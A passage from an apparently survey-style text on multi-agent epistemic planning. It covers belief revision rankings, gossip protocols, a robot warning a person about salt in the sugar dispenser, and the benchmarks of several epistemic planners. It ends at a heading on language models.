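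| After "it isn't at office 2" | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

After the first statement he believes that the parcel is at office 2 under both rules, but the rankings already differ. After the second, he goes to office 3 under the radical rule but back to office 1 under the conservative rule, although the neighbour has told him that the parcel isn't there. To get him to office 3, a speaker must therefore either know how he revises his beliefs or say "it's at office 3", which works under both rules.

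### Which rankings an agent can reach

For a single agent, one can ask directly which rankings some sequence of inputs can produce from her present one. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, answered this for ten revision rules. The inputs can be any consistent statements about plain facts. A ranking in which all worlds tie is called flat, and an agent with a flat ranking has no beliefs about the facts. These are the results if there are at least two plain facts:

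| Rule | Build any ranking from the flat one | Turn any ranking upside down | Make any two worlds tie | Return to the flat ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lexicographic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Restrained | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Very radical | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moderate severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deep severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
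| Plain severe | No | No | Yes | No |
| Full meet | No | No | Yes | No |
| Radical (not the radical upgrade above) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can break ties but never create them. One builds a ranking with these rules from the bottom up. For example, starting from a flat ranking of the three offices, one can get the ranking 2, 3, 1 by saying "it's at office 1", then "it's at office 3", then "it's at office 2". Each statement moves one office to the top. The method works from any starting ranking, provided that worlds tied in the target are already tied at the start. Since the rules can't create ties, they can reach no other targets.

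The four rules from very radical to deep severe can reach every ranking except the flat one, from any starting point. Very radical revision keeps the order of the worlds where the input is true and makes all the others tie at the bottom. Suppose the father's ranking is 1, 2, 3 and the target is a tie between offices 1 and 2, with office 3 below them. Telling him "it's at office 1 or 2" changes nothing, because he must first stop ranking office 1 above office 2. Hearing "it's at office 3" makes those two tie at the bottom, and hearing "it's at office 1 or 2" then moves them to the top together.

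Liberatore proved that no rule meeting two common requirements can return an agent to the flat ranking, in which all worlds are equally plausible. The requirements are that the agent always believes the latest input and that a tautology changes nothing. Suppose an input A did produce the flat ranking. Since the agent believes A, it would be true in all the most plausible worlds, which here are all the worlds. A would then be a tautology and would have changed nothing, so the ranking must have been flat already.

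The rule called radical revision avoids this result by violating the first requirement. If an agent hears something that is true only in her least plausible worlds, she rejects it and also loses all her other beliefs. After that, her ranking can never have more than two levels.

Combining full meet revision with lexicographic revision makes every ranking reachable except the flat one. Full meet revision puts the most plausible worlds where the input is true at the top and makes all the others tie, leaving at most two levels. Lexicographic revision can then split these levels. Stipulating that a tautology erases all beliefs makes the flat ranking reachable too, but Liberatore found this artificial and left open whether a well-motivated rule can reach every ranking.

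These results don't require the inputs to be true. In the example that produced the ranking 2, 3, 1, at most one of the three statements can be true. Speakers who make only true statements can achieve less, because under both the radical and the conservative upgrade, a true statement never moves a less plausible world above the actual one. For example, if the student has passed and already finds this more plausible than having failed, no true statement will make her believe that she failed.

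Liberatore's method for severe revision uses about as many inputs as the target ranking has levels, even if the target hardly differs from the present ranking. An earlier paper, *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore 2023), treats a sequence of inputs as a way of storing the ranking it produces. With natural revision, such a sequence need not be exponentially longer than a list of the ranking's levels. Different sequences can produce the same ranking, as *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) discusses for lexicographic revision, so a planner may be able to leave out some inputs.

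### Plans for what the agent expects

A planner usually has only certain actions available, and some of them may have several possible outcomes. At a 2012 seminar, Andersen and colleagues presented an approach that uses plausibility to judge plans that might fail. In their example, a woman at the top of the stairs to her dark basement wants to get down unharmed. She will probably trip in the dark but certainly won't if the light is on. The switch is beside her, and she believes, but doesn't know, that the bulb works.

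| Plan | When it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Go down in the dark | If she is lucky | Weak |
| Turn on the light, then go down | If the bulb works, as she expects | Strong plausibility |
| Turn on the light. If it stays dark, switch off, replace the bulb and switch on again. Then go down | Always | Strong |

If she can't replace the bulb, there is no strong plan. The other two plans are both weak plans, so weak planning doesn't help her choose between them. The sensible plan is a strong plausibility plan, which has to work in all the outcomes she finds most plausible. A weak plausibility plan has to work in at least one of them, as with a plan that succeeds only if a fair coin lands the right way up.

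In these models, each action also includes a plausibility ranking of its events. After an action, one world is more plausible than another if a more plausible event led to it. If the two events are equally plausible, the new worlds are ranked as the old ones were. A radical upgrade with φ is an action with two events, "φ is true" and "φ is false", where the agent finds the first more plausible.

A strong plausibility plan must ensure that, in the outcomes the agent expects, she knows she has reached the goal and doesn't just believe it. Andersen and colleagues illustrate what this requires with a customer who tries to pay by card although she believes her account is empty. She expects the payment to fail, but if it does, she won't know whether the account is empty or the card reader is broken. The outcome she expects therefore includes a world she finds very implausible, in which the account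 has money and the reader is broken. A plan that continues from there has to work in that world too.

The algorithm builds a tree of actions and the outcomes the agent will be able to tell apart. To find a strong plausibility plan, it only has to reach the goal from the most plausible outcomes, so it never examines more of the tree than a search for a strong plan would. It doesn't continue from a state that occurred earlier on the same branch.

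The search always ends because a single agent still has only finitely many states. If two worlds she can't tell apart have the same facts, only the more plausible one matters. With one plain fact, there are 5 ranked groups of worlds instead of the 3 unranked ones in section 6, and with two facts there are 149 instead of 15. The algorithm finds a plan of the requested type whenever one exists. If something unexpected happens while she carries it out, she can plan again from there.

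### Correcting someone else's expectation

Andersen and colleagues considered only one agent. In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger used plausibility models with several agents to work out what a robot should tell a person. In their example, Hanna is about to put sugar in her coffee, but the sugar dispenser contains salt. She also wrongly believes that the car behind her house is red. The robot knows about both mistakes, but only the one about the salt will spoil her coffee.

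The model for the coffee has a sugar world, which Hanna finds more plausible, and a salt world, which is the actual one. An announcement is relevant if three conditions hold:

- Nothing is wrong yet.
- Hanna's next actions will have a bad result, which she doesn't expect.
- If the robot makes the announcement first, she will expect the bad result and can change her plans.

The robot can construct such an announcement without a list of candidates. It collects the worlds where the outcome Hanna finds most plausible is good, and announces that the actual world isn't among them. In the example, only the sugar world qualifies, so the announcement amounts to "it isn't sugar". Bolander and Grosinger proved that if any announcement is relevant, this one is too, as long as the bad result is described in terms of plain facts.

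This is a small case of synthesis. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the model that results from Hanna's actions, although that model can be much larger than the descriptions of the starting state and the actions. The robot also has to predict what she will do, because if it waits until she has poured the salt, it can save her from drinking the coffee but not from having to make a new cup. The definition of relevance doesn't require the announcement to be true, so an honest robot has to check this separately.

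### Talking until everyone agrees

When several agents can speak, the goal may be for the whole group to have the same beliefs. Baltag and Smets studied how agents can achieve this by communicating, first in *Talking Your Way into Agreement* (2009) and then in *Protocols for belief merge* (2013). In one kind of protocol, the agents take turns saying sincerely and publicly what they believe. The listeners trust each statement and respond to it with a radical upgrade. Each speaker continues until she has conveyed her whole ranking.

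The result can depend on who speaks first. Suppose Anne thinks a parcel is at office 1 or 2, which she finds equally plausible, and finds office 3 less plausible. Bill ranks the offices 3, 2, 1, from most to least plausible.

- If Anne begins, she says "it's at office 1 or 2". Bill's ranking becomes 2, 1, 3. He now sincerely says "it's at office 2", and Anne's ranking becomes 2, 1, 3 as well.
- If Bill begins, he says "it's at office 3" and then "it's at office 2 or 3". Anne's ranking becomes 3, 2, 1, the same as his, and she has nothing to add.

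They agree on office 2 if Anne speaks first and on office 3 if Bill does. The first speaker's ranking takes priority, and the next speaker can only break the ties it leaves. If it has no ties, the others adopt it unchanged. So whoever sets the order of speaking can decide what the group will believe. This problem doesn't arise when agents pool plain facts they know, because these are all true and can't conflict.

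In Velázquez-Quesada's *Reliability-Based Preference Dynamics*, all agents announce their rankings at the same time and give priority to the speakers they consider more reliable. If they all agree on who is more reliable, they end up with the same ranking, and the order of speaking no longer matters. They may still all be wrong, so Gierasimczuk (2026) examines which ways of merging beliefs let a group of learning agents converge to the truth.

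### Planning with false beliefs about beliefs

Engesser and colleagues wanted to plan for goals such as giving one agent a false belief while another's beliefs stay correct. Their language has two basic expressions. An agent has a "true belief about p" if she is right about whether p is true. She has a "mere belief about p" if she has an opinion on it but doesn't know. Together, these describe four situations:

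| | True belief about p | Mere belief about p |
|---|---|---|
| She observes whether p is true | Yes | No |
| Her belief happens to be right | Yes | Yes |
| Her belief is false | No | Yes |
| She has no belief about p | No | No |

Actions can change a fact, or make an agent start or stop observing something. In the story of Sally and Ann from section 6, let p mean that the marble is in the basket:

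1. Sally sees the marble in the basket, so she observes p.
2. She leaves the room and stops observing it. Her belief is now only a mere belief, but it is still right.
3. Ann moves the marble to the box. Sally's belief doesn't change, so it becomes false.
4. Sally secretly looks through the window and starts observing p again. She now knows that the marble is in the box.

Product update failed on steps like the last one. Here the step needs no ranking, because if Sally is wrong about p, only one other possibility remains. The language also describes beliefs about beliefs. For example, Ann doesn't see Sally at the window, so she wrongly thinks that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket.

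Engesser and colleagues call an expression such as "Ann has a true belief about whether Sally has a mere belief about p" an atom. They proved that atoms are logically independent if no agent's belief is directly about her own belief. Any combination of true and false atoms is then possible, so a classical planner can treat each atom as an ordinary fact. The method limits beliefs about beliefs to two levels. With two agents and one plain fact, this leaves 13 atoms. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning.

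Because the system is so simple, its agents never forget or lose a belief, and its language can't express that Sally believes the marble is in the box or the drawer without believing that it is in either one. It also can't express that Ann knows Sally isn't observing the marble but has no idea what Sally believes about it. To know that Sally isn't observing it, Ann has to know the truth values of both of Sally's atoms, and these also determine whether Sally's belief is true, false or absent.

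## Gossip: protocols that agents run on their own knowledge, from 2014

In the gossip problem, n agents each start with one secret. They can communicate only through two-person telephone calls, in which the callers tell each other every secret they know. The goal is for every agent to become an expert, which means knowing all the secrets. Because no facts change and nothing has to stay hidden, gossip is the best-understood epistemic goal for several agents and a common test for the planners in section 10.

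Someone who can schedule all the calls needs 2n − 4 of them if there are at least four agents. According to *Clean handshake sequences* (2026), mathematicians proved this independently four times. With four agents, four calls are enough:

| Call | a has | b has | c has | d has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c | d |
| a and b | ab | ab | c | d |
| c and d | ab | ab | cd | cd |
| a and c | abcd | ab | abcd | cd |
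| b and d | abcd | abcd | abcd | abcd |

If there are more agents, a calls each of the others before these four calls and again afterwards, which adds 2(n − 4) calls.

Choosing each call to spread as many secrets as possible can take more calls than necessary. Suppose there are four agents, and a and b have already talked. If a then calls c, they learn three new secrets in total, while c and d would learn only two by talking to each other. But choosing the call between a and c leads to five calls overall instead of four. *Greedy Gossiping* (2025) shows that this greedy method always takes 2n − 3 calls for n agents.

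### Calling without a scheduler

Agents who decide for themselves can't follow this schedule. For the second call, c would have to choose d, but she doesn't know who made the first call. In *Knowledge and Gossip* (2014), Attamah, van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore studied protocols in which each agent uses what she knows to decide whom to call, as in the knowledge-based programs of section 2. If several agents want to call at the same time, an arbiter picks one of them.

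The simplest of these protocols, Learn New Secrets, lets an agent call anyone whose secret they don't have. After a call, the two callers have each other's secrets, so the same pair never talks twice. With n agents, the calls must therefore end after at most n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs. Everyone is then an expert, because anyone who still lacked a secret could call its owner.

The agents can end up making the maximum number of calls. With four agents, this happens if a calls everybody, b then calls everybody except a, and c finally calls d, which gives the six calls ab, ac, ad, bc, bd and cd. If the agents happen to choose well, they need only 2n − 4 calls.

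What agents know about each other also depends on how much they notice of other people's calls. Attamah and colleagues distinguished three cases:

- In an observed call, the others see who is talking but don't hear what they say. It is then always common knowledge who has which secrets.
- In a synchronous call, the others know that a call is taking place but not who is talking, as if everyone had a common clock that ticks once per call.
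- In an asynchronous call, the others notice nothing.

The type of call doesn't affect which secrets the callers learn, so Learn New Secrets works with all three. *When Are Two Gossips the Same?* (2018) compares the types of call more systematically and identifies 18.

Under a more permissive rule, the calls may never end. Suppose you may call anyone if you consider it possible that one of you will learn something. With synchronous calls, calls between a and b can then alternate with calls between c and d forever. Each time c and d talk, a considers it possible that the call was between b and c, so she may call b again. If you must know that one of you will learn something, the calls always end.

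Without a scheduler, no protocol can guarantee four calls for four agents. Apt and Wojtczak (2019), in *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips*, proved this for asynchronous calls:

1. Suppose the first two calls are ab and cd. Whoever makes the third call took part in one of these and can't tell whether the other has happened. She could therefore have made her call immediately after her own first one.
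2. So under any protocol, the first two calls may have an agent in common. They then leave out at least one of the four agents.
3. Nobody else has that agent's secret yet, and each call can pass it to at most one more person. At least three more calls are necessary, which makes five.

In one protocol with 2n − 3 calls, one agent calls everybody, and then calls everybody again except the last person she reached. This gives that agent a special role, whereas in Learn New Secrets all agents follow the same rule. In 2019 it was still an open problem to prove that no protocol can guarantee 2n − 4 calls for more than four agents.

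### When agents need each other's numbers

In dynamic gossip, agents can call only people whose telephone number they have, and callers exchange all their numbers as well as their secrets. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues (2017), in *Epistemic protocols for dynamic gossip*, characterised several protocols by the networks on which they always succeed. Three agents are enough to show that Learn New Secrets may succeed always, sometimes or never:

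| Numbers at the start | Does everyone become an expert? |
|---|---|
| b has the numbers of a and c | Always |
| a has b's number, and b and c have each other's | Only if a calls b first |
| a and c both have b's number | Never |

In the second network, if a calls b first, she gets c's number and every continuation succeeds. If b and c talk first, the only possible next call is from a to b. That call makes a and b experts, but c still lacks a's secret and doesn't have her number. Agent a now has c's number, but the rule doesn't let her call because she already has c's secret. In the third network, if a calls b before c does, a never gets c's number, and nobody calls her because b and c both have her secret after they talk.

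Networks in which agents can't pass on numbers are harder. Apt and Wojtczak proved that if everyone can talk only to a central agent a, no correct protocol can base its decisions only on which secrets the caller has:

- Once a is an expert, her secrets no longer change. She can't make any more calls, because a rule that allowed one would allow them forever.
- The agent who talked to a just before the call that made a an expert still lacks a secret, so she must call a. But her own secrets haven't changed since they talked. The rule would therefore have let her call again immediately, and then again without end.

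The rule has to depend on what the caller knows about the other person. One rule that works on any connected network is to call a neighbour if you have a secret and don't know whether she has it too.

### Using common knowledge of the rule

In the second network of the table, the agents can avoid failure if b and c wait until a has called. *Strengthening Gossip Protocols using Protocol-Dependent Knowledge* (van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and colleagues, 2019) studies such additional restrictions, which it calls strengthenings. It assumes synchronous calls and common knowledge of the protocol and the initial network. A strengthening must be the same for all agents and can't mention them by name. Each caller must also know that the strengthening permits her call.

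Two of their strengthenings require agents to look ahead:

- Under the hard version, an agent may make a call only if she *knows* that everyone can still become an expert afterwards.
- Under the soft version, it is enough that she *considers this possible*.

Suppose a has c's number, and b has the numbers of c and d. Learn New Secrets can run in 21 ways on this network, but only four succeed. All four begin with b calling c and then a calling c. The soft version permits only these four.

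The hard version permits b to call c but permits no calls after that. Agent a notices that somebody has made a call, but she can't tell whether b called c or d. If b called d, success is no longer possible, so a doesn't know that her own call can still lead to success. Yet b wouldn't have called d if she had looked ahead. The hard version doesn't account for this because it is defined on the assumption that the other agents follow only the original rule. Strengthening the protocol again in the same way, now on the assumption that everyone follows the hard version, rules out even the first call.

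No strengthening can help on a network where every run fails, such as the third in the table. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues proved, by analyzing a six-agent network in detail, that no strengthening of Learn New Secrets succeeds on every network.

### Knowing that everyone knows

After the four calls in the first table everyone is an expert, but nobody knows this yet. A harder goal is for everyone to know that everyone has all the secrets. Call this level 2, with level 1 as the original goal. At level 3, everyone knows that level 2 holds, and so on. For at least four agents, these are the smallest numbers of calls:

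| Goal | Asynchronous calls, secrets only | Asynchronous calls, secrets and knowledge | Common clock and a schedule that everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2n − 4 | 2n − 4 | 2n − 4 |
| Level 2 | n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2 | 3(n − 2) | 2n − 4 |
| Level k, for k of at least 3 | Impossible | (k + 1)(n − 2) | 2n − 4 |
| Common knowledge | Impossible | Impossible | 2n − 4 |

In the last column, it becomes common knowledge that everyone is an expert when the clock shows that the last scheduled call is over. Without a clock, more than two agents cannot reach this common knowledge, for the same reason as with the generals' messages in section 2. Apt and Wojtczak proved that when calls are asynchronous and carry only secrets, three or more agents have common knowledge only of statements that are true after every possible sequence of calls.

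The bound (k + 1)(n − 2) comes from Herzig and Maffre's *How to share knowledge by gossiping*, where callers also tell each other what they know about other agents' knowledge. In the earlier four-agent schedule, after the calls ab, cd, ac and bd, agents a and c know that both of them are experts, and b and d know the same about themselves. If a and b now talk, they both learn that everyone is an expert. Agents c and d learn the same by calling each other, so six calls reach level 2. Repeating ac and bd gives level 3, and so on.

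Each further level can be reached in n − 2 calls, but no fewer. Until the call that completes level k, at least one agent lacks something that the level requires, so immediately after that call only the two callers can know that level k holds. At most one more agent can learn this in each later call, so informing the other n − 2 agents takes n − 2 more calls.

If callers exchange only secrets, an agent usually has to talk to each of the others to find out whether they are experts. *You can only be lucky once* (van Ditmarsch and Gattinger, 2024) showed that level 2 then takes n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2 calls. Connecting n people takes at least n − 1 calls, so the first n − 2 can't make anyone an expert. After that, every pair must have a call that leaves both of them experts. With ten agents this takes 53 calls, or 24 if they may also share what they know about each other.

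Sometimes an agent can work out that somebody is an expert without calling her. Suppose the calls are ab, cd, bd, ad and ac. In the fourth call, a finds that d is already an expert, so d must have become one in a call with b or c. In the fifth, a finds that c wasn't an expert, so d's call must have been with b, which made b an expert too. But b still has to talk to a to find out that a is an expert, so this doesn't reduce the number of calls needed for level 2.

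Level 3 can't be reached because calls between experts all look the same. When agent a learns in a call with b that everyone is an expert, she considers it possible that b hasn't learned this yet. She can't find out from any later call, because there are no secrets left to pass on.

Agents may learn more if they follow a known rule about when to stop. *Everyone Knows that Everyone Knows* (2020) considers agents who stop making or answering calls once they know that everyone is an expert. If this rule is common knowledge, a caller who gets no answer can conclude that everyone is an expert.

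### Keeping some secrets

In *Simple epistemic planning*, Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016) added goals of ignorance, such as keeping a particular agent from learning a particular secret. Deciding whether a suitable sequence of calls exists is NP-complete with such goals but takes only polynomial time without them.

The order of the calls now matters more, because callers must still share every secret they know. Suppose four agents want everyone to learn every secret, except that a must not learn c's and b must not learn d's. The calls ab, ad, bc and cd, in that order, achieve this.

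Herzig and Maffre also considered the case where a must not learn c's secret and c must not learn a's. They concluded that no solution exists, because nobody can talk to both a and c. It's true that nobody can talk to both, but there is a solution in which a talks only to b, and c only to d. If the calls are bd, ab, cd and bd, then b and d learn all the secrets, a learns all but c's, and c learns all but a's.

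### Calls with errors

*Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that agents always hear each other correctly. Each secret is a 0 or a 1, and at most once in the whole process, a listener hears the wrong value for one secret. The calls are synchronous.

After a single call from b, agent a may have the right value of b's secret, but she doesn't know that it is right. If b tells her the same value again, she knows it is right, because at most one error can occur and it would take two to make both values wrong. If the values differ, she knows that the error has already occurred, so a third call will give her the right value. Two agents therefore need at least two calls instead of one, even if no error occurs.

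Once an agent knows the right value, she discards the wrong one and doesn't accept it from anyone else, so the group can correct an error without a central authority. Cignarale and colleagues gave examples showing that agents need more calls than in error-free gossip, but they didn't determine the minimum.

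## Programs that find epistemic plans, 2015 to 2026

Because product update can make epistemic states grow with every step, most of the programs written since 2015 store something simpler, which leaves some goals or actions that they can't express:

| Design | What the planner stores | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by possible starts | For each possible starting situation, the facts now and who can tell it from the others | False beliefs |
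| Translation by nested beliefs | One ordinary fact for each nested belief, up to a fixed depth | "Or" inside a belief, deeper nesting |
| Knowledge base | A formula about everyone's beliefs | Most common knowledge |
| Search over epistemic states | All the worlds and relations | Very little in theory, more in existing programs |
| Perspectives | The history of plain facts and who could see what | Partial information, such as "it's in the box or the drawer" |

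### Translating into classical planning

Classical planners are fast, so two groups translated epistemic tasks into a form these planners accept. Kominis and Geffner (2015), in *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning*, assumed that all agents start with the same information and that everyone notices every action, although only some may see its result. They also assumed that actions have fixed effects, so all uncertainty is about the starting situation.

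In one of their examples, a, b and c are in rooms 1, 2 and 3 of a corridor with four rooms. Agent a can check in room 2 whether q is true. When she speaks, people in her room and the neighbouring rooms hear her. She wants c, but not b, to know whether q is true. There are two possible starts, one where q is true and one where it is false, and at first nobody can tell them apart. The shortest plan is for a to go to room 2, check q, walk to room 4 and speak. Checking lets a tell the two starts apart, and speaking lets c do so, but b is too far away to hear. The goal "c knows q" becomes the ordinary condition that q is true and c can tell the actual start from every start that would make q false now.

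The planner can also find plans that depend on what people say about their own knowledge. Suppose a, b and c each have a number from 1 to 3 on their forehead, one number is the sum of the other two, and each person sees only the others' numbers. Agent a can always learn her number if b says whether he knows that he has 1, and then c does the same. She is unsure at first only if she sees a 1 and a 2, in which case she has 1 or 3. Whichever of b and c has the 1 will know it if a has 3 but not if she has 1, so his answer tells her which number she has.

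The number of possible initial states never grows, so planning is decidable, but the translation grows with the square of that number. The muddy children puzzle with seven children has 128 possible initial states, and its translation has 61,504 facts. The fastest planner setting found a 14-step plan in 55 seconds, while another planner found none within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The agents' relations always satisfy S5, so this method can't represent the telephone call in section 1, which b doesn't suspect.

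*Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2015) presents a translation that does allow false beliefs. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) extends it and tests it more widely. The program plans from one agent's point of view. It creates an ordinary fact for each statement such as "b believes p" or "c considers it possible that b believes p", up to a chosen depth of nesting.

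A classical planner would treat these facts as unrelated, and might let b believe both p and not-p. The translation prevents this by adding effects to the actions. Suppose a tells b that p is true, and the designer has written only the effect "b believes p". The translated action has four effects:

| Effect | Reason |
|---|---|
| Add "b believes p" | The designer wrote it |
| Delete "b considers not-p possible" | It contradicts "b believes p" |
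| Add "b considers p possible" | Beliefs must be consistent |
| Delete "b believes not-p" | It contradicts "b considers p possible" |

So if b wrongly believed not-p, the message simply replaces that belief.

The designer can also specify that b believes a only if he trusts her. If the planning agent doesn't know whether b trusts a, the action carries out only the two deletions, leaving open whether b believes p. If c is in the room and notices the conversation, the translation also adds "c believes that b believes p", along with its consequences. Facts that everyone always knows, such as the layout of the rooms, don't need these nested copies.

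When an action has several possible outcomes, such as "yes" and "no" in answer to a question, the planner produces a policy that covers all of them. The policy may repeat an action until the required outcome occurs, on the assumption that every outcome will eventually occur. Muise and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for questions, since somebody who has answered "no" will probably say "no" again.

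Each level of nesting multiplies the number of belief facts by twice the number of agents, because each agent may believe something or only consider it possible. Muise and colleagues measured the effect in a corridor problem that has just one secret and always takes eight actions:

| Agents | Depth | Facts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.1 seconds |
| 7 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.8 seconds |
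| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 16 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 59 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | Out of memory after 30 minutes of translation |
| 7 | 5 | Unknown | Out of memory during translation |

Long plans are much less of a problem than deep nesting. In a task where four agents search for survivors, the program found a 73-action plan in about nine seconds. Muise and colleagues reported that most of the interesting uses they had found need a nesting depth of only 1 or 2.

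### Keeping a formula and revising it

*A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes MEPK, a planner that stores everyone's beliefs as a formula that may contain "or" and any depth of nesting. It can represent an agent who believes that a box is in room 1 or room 3, looks into room 1, doesn't see it, and should conclude that it is in room 3. A planner that can't store "or" inside a belief has trouble with this simple search. MEPK's plans are trees that branch on what the agents observe.

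MEPK revises the formula when an agent learns something about an unchanged world, and updates it when an action changes the world. Suppose two lamps are either both on or both off. If you learn that the left lamp is on, you can conclude that the right one is on too. But if somebody switches the left lamp on, you can't conclude this, because the right one may have been off and stayed off.

Revision also helps with the case of the overconfident student from section 8. When she learns that she failed, the planner looks for beliefs that fit the news and are as close as possible to her old ones.

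MEPK rewrites formulas in a normal form to make such calculations manageable. For each agent, this form lists cases she considers possible and states that she considers nothing outside them possible. The planner can then quickly check whether a formula is consistent, but the rewriting can make the formula exponentially longer.

MEPK handles common knowledge only of plain facts that never change, for example that each box is in exactly one room. What one agent tells another should become common knowledge between them, but the designer has to approximate this with a few levels of "a knows that b knows".

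### Searching over whole epistemic states

The EFP family of planners keeps all the worlds and relations, so it can represent common knowledge and beliefs of any depth. The designer describes actions in mA\*, a language with simple statements about what an action "causes", what an agent "determines" by it, or what an agent "announces". Event models give these statements their meaning. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020) tested two ways of storing states in EFP 2.0. One uses worlds and relations, and the other uses "possibilities", each of which consists of the plain facts and, for each agent, the set of possibilities she can't rule out.

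A state doesn't get larger just because a goal mentions deeper beliefs, although checking such a goal means following longer chains of worlds. The main difficulty is the number of states to search. Muise and colleagues compared their program with EFP 2.0 on Grapevine, a variant of the gossip problem in which agents move between three rooms and tell secrets, truthfully or not, to everyone in the same room. These are the times in seconds for four agents:

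| Parts of the goal | Depth | Muise and colleagues | EFP 2.0 | EFP 2.0, irrelevant facts removed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 39 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2,698 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | Over an hour | Not reported |
| 2 | 2 | 9.3 | 48 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.3 | 3,413 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.8 | Over an hour | Not reported |

With eight agents, EFP 2.0 ran out of memory, while the translation method took about ten minutes at depth 2.

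Much of the difference comes from irrelevant facts. Without them, EFP 2.0 was about ten times faster than the translation on the smallest goal of depth 2. The test also used only shallow beliefs without "or", which suits the translation. In earlier comparisons on tasks about knowledge, the translation was faster than the EFP planners at small depths and slower at greater ones.

EFP 2.0 can express less than mA\* allows. Its agents can lie only to listeners who don't already have a belief about the matter, so Muise and colleagues couldn't use it for their corridor problem, where a lie can replace an earlier belief.

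### Working out beliefs from what agents have seen

In the approach that Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky developed, beginning with *What you get is what you see* (2019), the planner stores only plain facts, not beliefs, and calculates what an agent knows from what she can see. The designer supplies a rule for who sees what and doesn't have to describe how each action affects beliefs.

The original method covered only knowledge. In 2023 its developers added beliefs, on the principle that people believe what they see, and otherwise what they last saw, unless they see evidence against it. Take the story of Sally and Ann from section 8:

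1. To find out what Sally believes, the planner goes back through the history to the last time she saw the marble. It was in the basket, so she believes that it still is.
2. To find out what Ann believes about Sally's belief, the planner first reconstructs the history as Ann saw it. It then works out what Sally would have seen in that version. Even if Sally has secretly looked through the window in the meantime, this version leaves that out.

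Each further level of nested belief repeats the calculation, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. But in the planner's model, an agent either believes one definite value for something or has no value for it. If Sally has worked out that the marble is in the box or the drawer, the planner records no location and evaluates "Sally believes it's in the box or the drawer" as unknown.

People don't always expect things to stay as they last saw them. Hu, Li and Xu (2024), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, let agents predict how a value has changed since they last saw it. In their example, agent a has a secret number that starts at 3 and goes up by 1 at each time step. She tells b and c the true number at time 1, when it is 4, and at time 3, when it is 6. Then c leaves, and a lies to b at time 6, saying the number is 7.

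At time 7 the true number is 10. Agent c has heard only true numbers and correctly predicts 10. Agent b draws a line through the last two numbers he heard and gets about 7.3. He also knows which numbers c heard, so he correctly believes that c believes the number is 10.

Hu and colleagues tested the program on nine goals with three agents in two rooms, and it solved them all. It used a simple breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones. Plans with four actions took less than three seconds to find, but two goals about what agent a believes about agent c's belief needed seven actions and took more than three minutes each. No other planner could handle these tasks, so there were no other times to compare. The designer must still specify in advance what kind of pattern each value follows.

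### Learning which states are close to the goal

Classical planners are fast largely because they use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal so that the search can try the most promising states first. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, trained a graph neural network to make these estimates for epistemic states. Graph neural networks suit this task because they process points and the links between them, and an epistemic state can be represented as worlds linked by relations.

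Their planner produced training data by exploring parts of the search space in practice tasks and labelling each state with its distance from the nearest goal it had found. The network took a state and the goal as input and learned to predict this distance. In the tests, the planner always continued from the state for which the predicted distance plus the number of actions taken so far was lowest.

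Briglia and colleagues compared this with breadth-first search in the same program, on 66 new tasks from the domains in which they had trained the networks:

| | Learned heuristic | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 59 | 61 |
| States examined | 64 | 242 |
| Time | 1.0 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Length of plan | 7 | 6 |

The last three rows are averages over the tasks that both methods solved, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The heuristic reduced the number of states examined by about three quarters but saved no time, because running the network on each state is slow. Briglia and colleagues expect to speed this up by evaluating many states at once.

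A network trained on only two domains and tested more widely produced a smaller gain. It reduced the number of states from 389 to 288, but the search took about three times as long as breadth-first search. It solved 64 of 75 tasks, compared with 62 for the best of four hand-designed heuristics.

### A common input language

These planners are hard to compare because most of them use their own language for describing tasks. For example, the smallest Grapevine task takes fewer than 100 lines in the language of Muise and colleagues. They needed more than 12,000 lines to describe it for MEPK, which then ran out of memory within seconds. They didn't consider this a fair test, since MEPK had to process all the extra effects that their translation had added.

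*The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, January 2026) defines EPDDL, a more ambitious standard than the earlier proposal *E-PDDL* (2021). EPDDL resembles PDDL, the usual language of classical planning, but is meant to cover everything that event models can express. It also lets designers state which fragment of the logic a task uses, so that they can compare planners on tasks that all the planners support. The document is the official guideline for the epistemic track of the 2026 International Planning Competition.

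Their main example adds uncertainty to a standard problem about stacking blocks. Four blocks are in three columns, and a camera above the table shows agent a only the top block of each column, so she doesn't know which column contains the fourth block. A second agent can also see the whole left column, and a third can also see the whole right column. If the fourth block is in the left column, the second agent knows where it is, while the third knows only that it isn't in the right column.

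### Language models with epistemic goals

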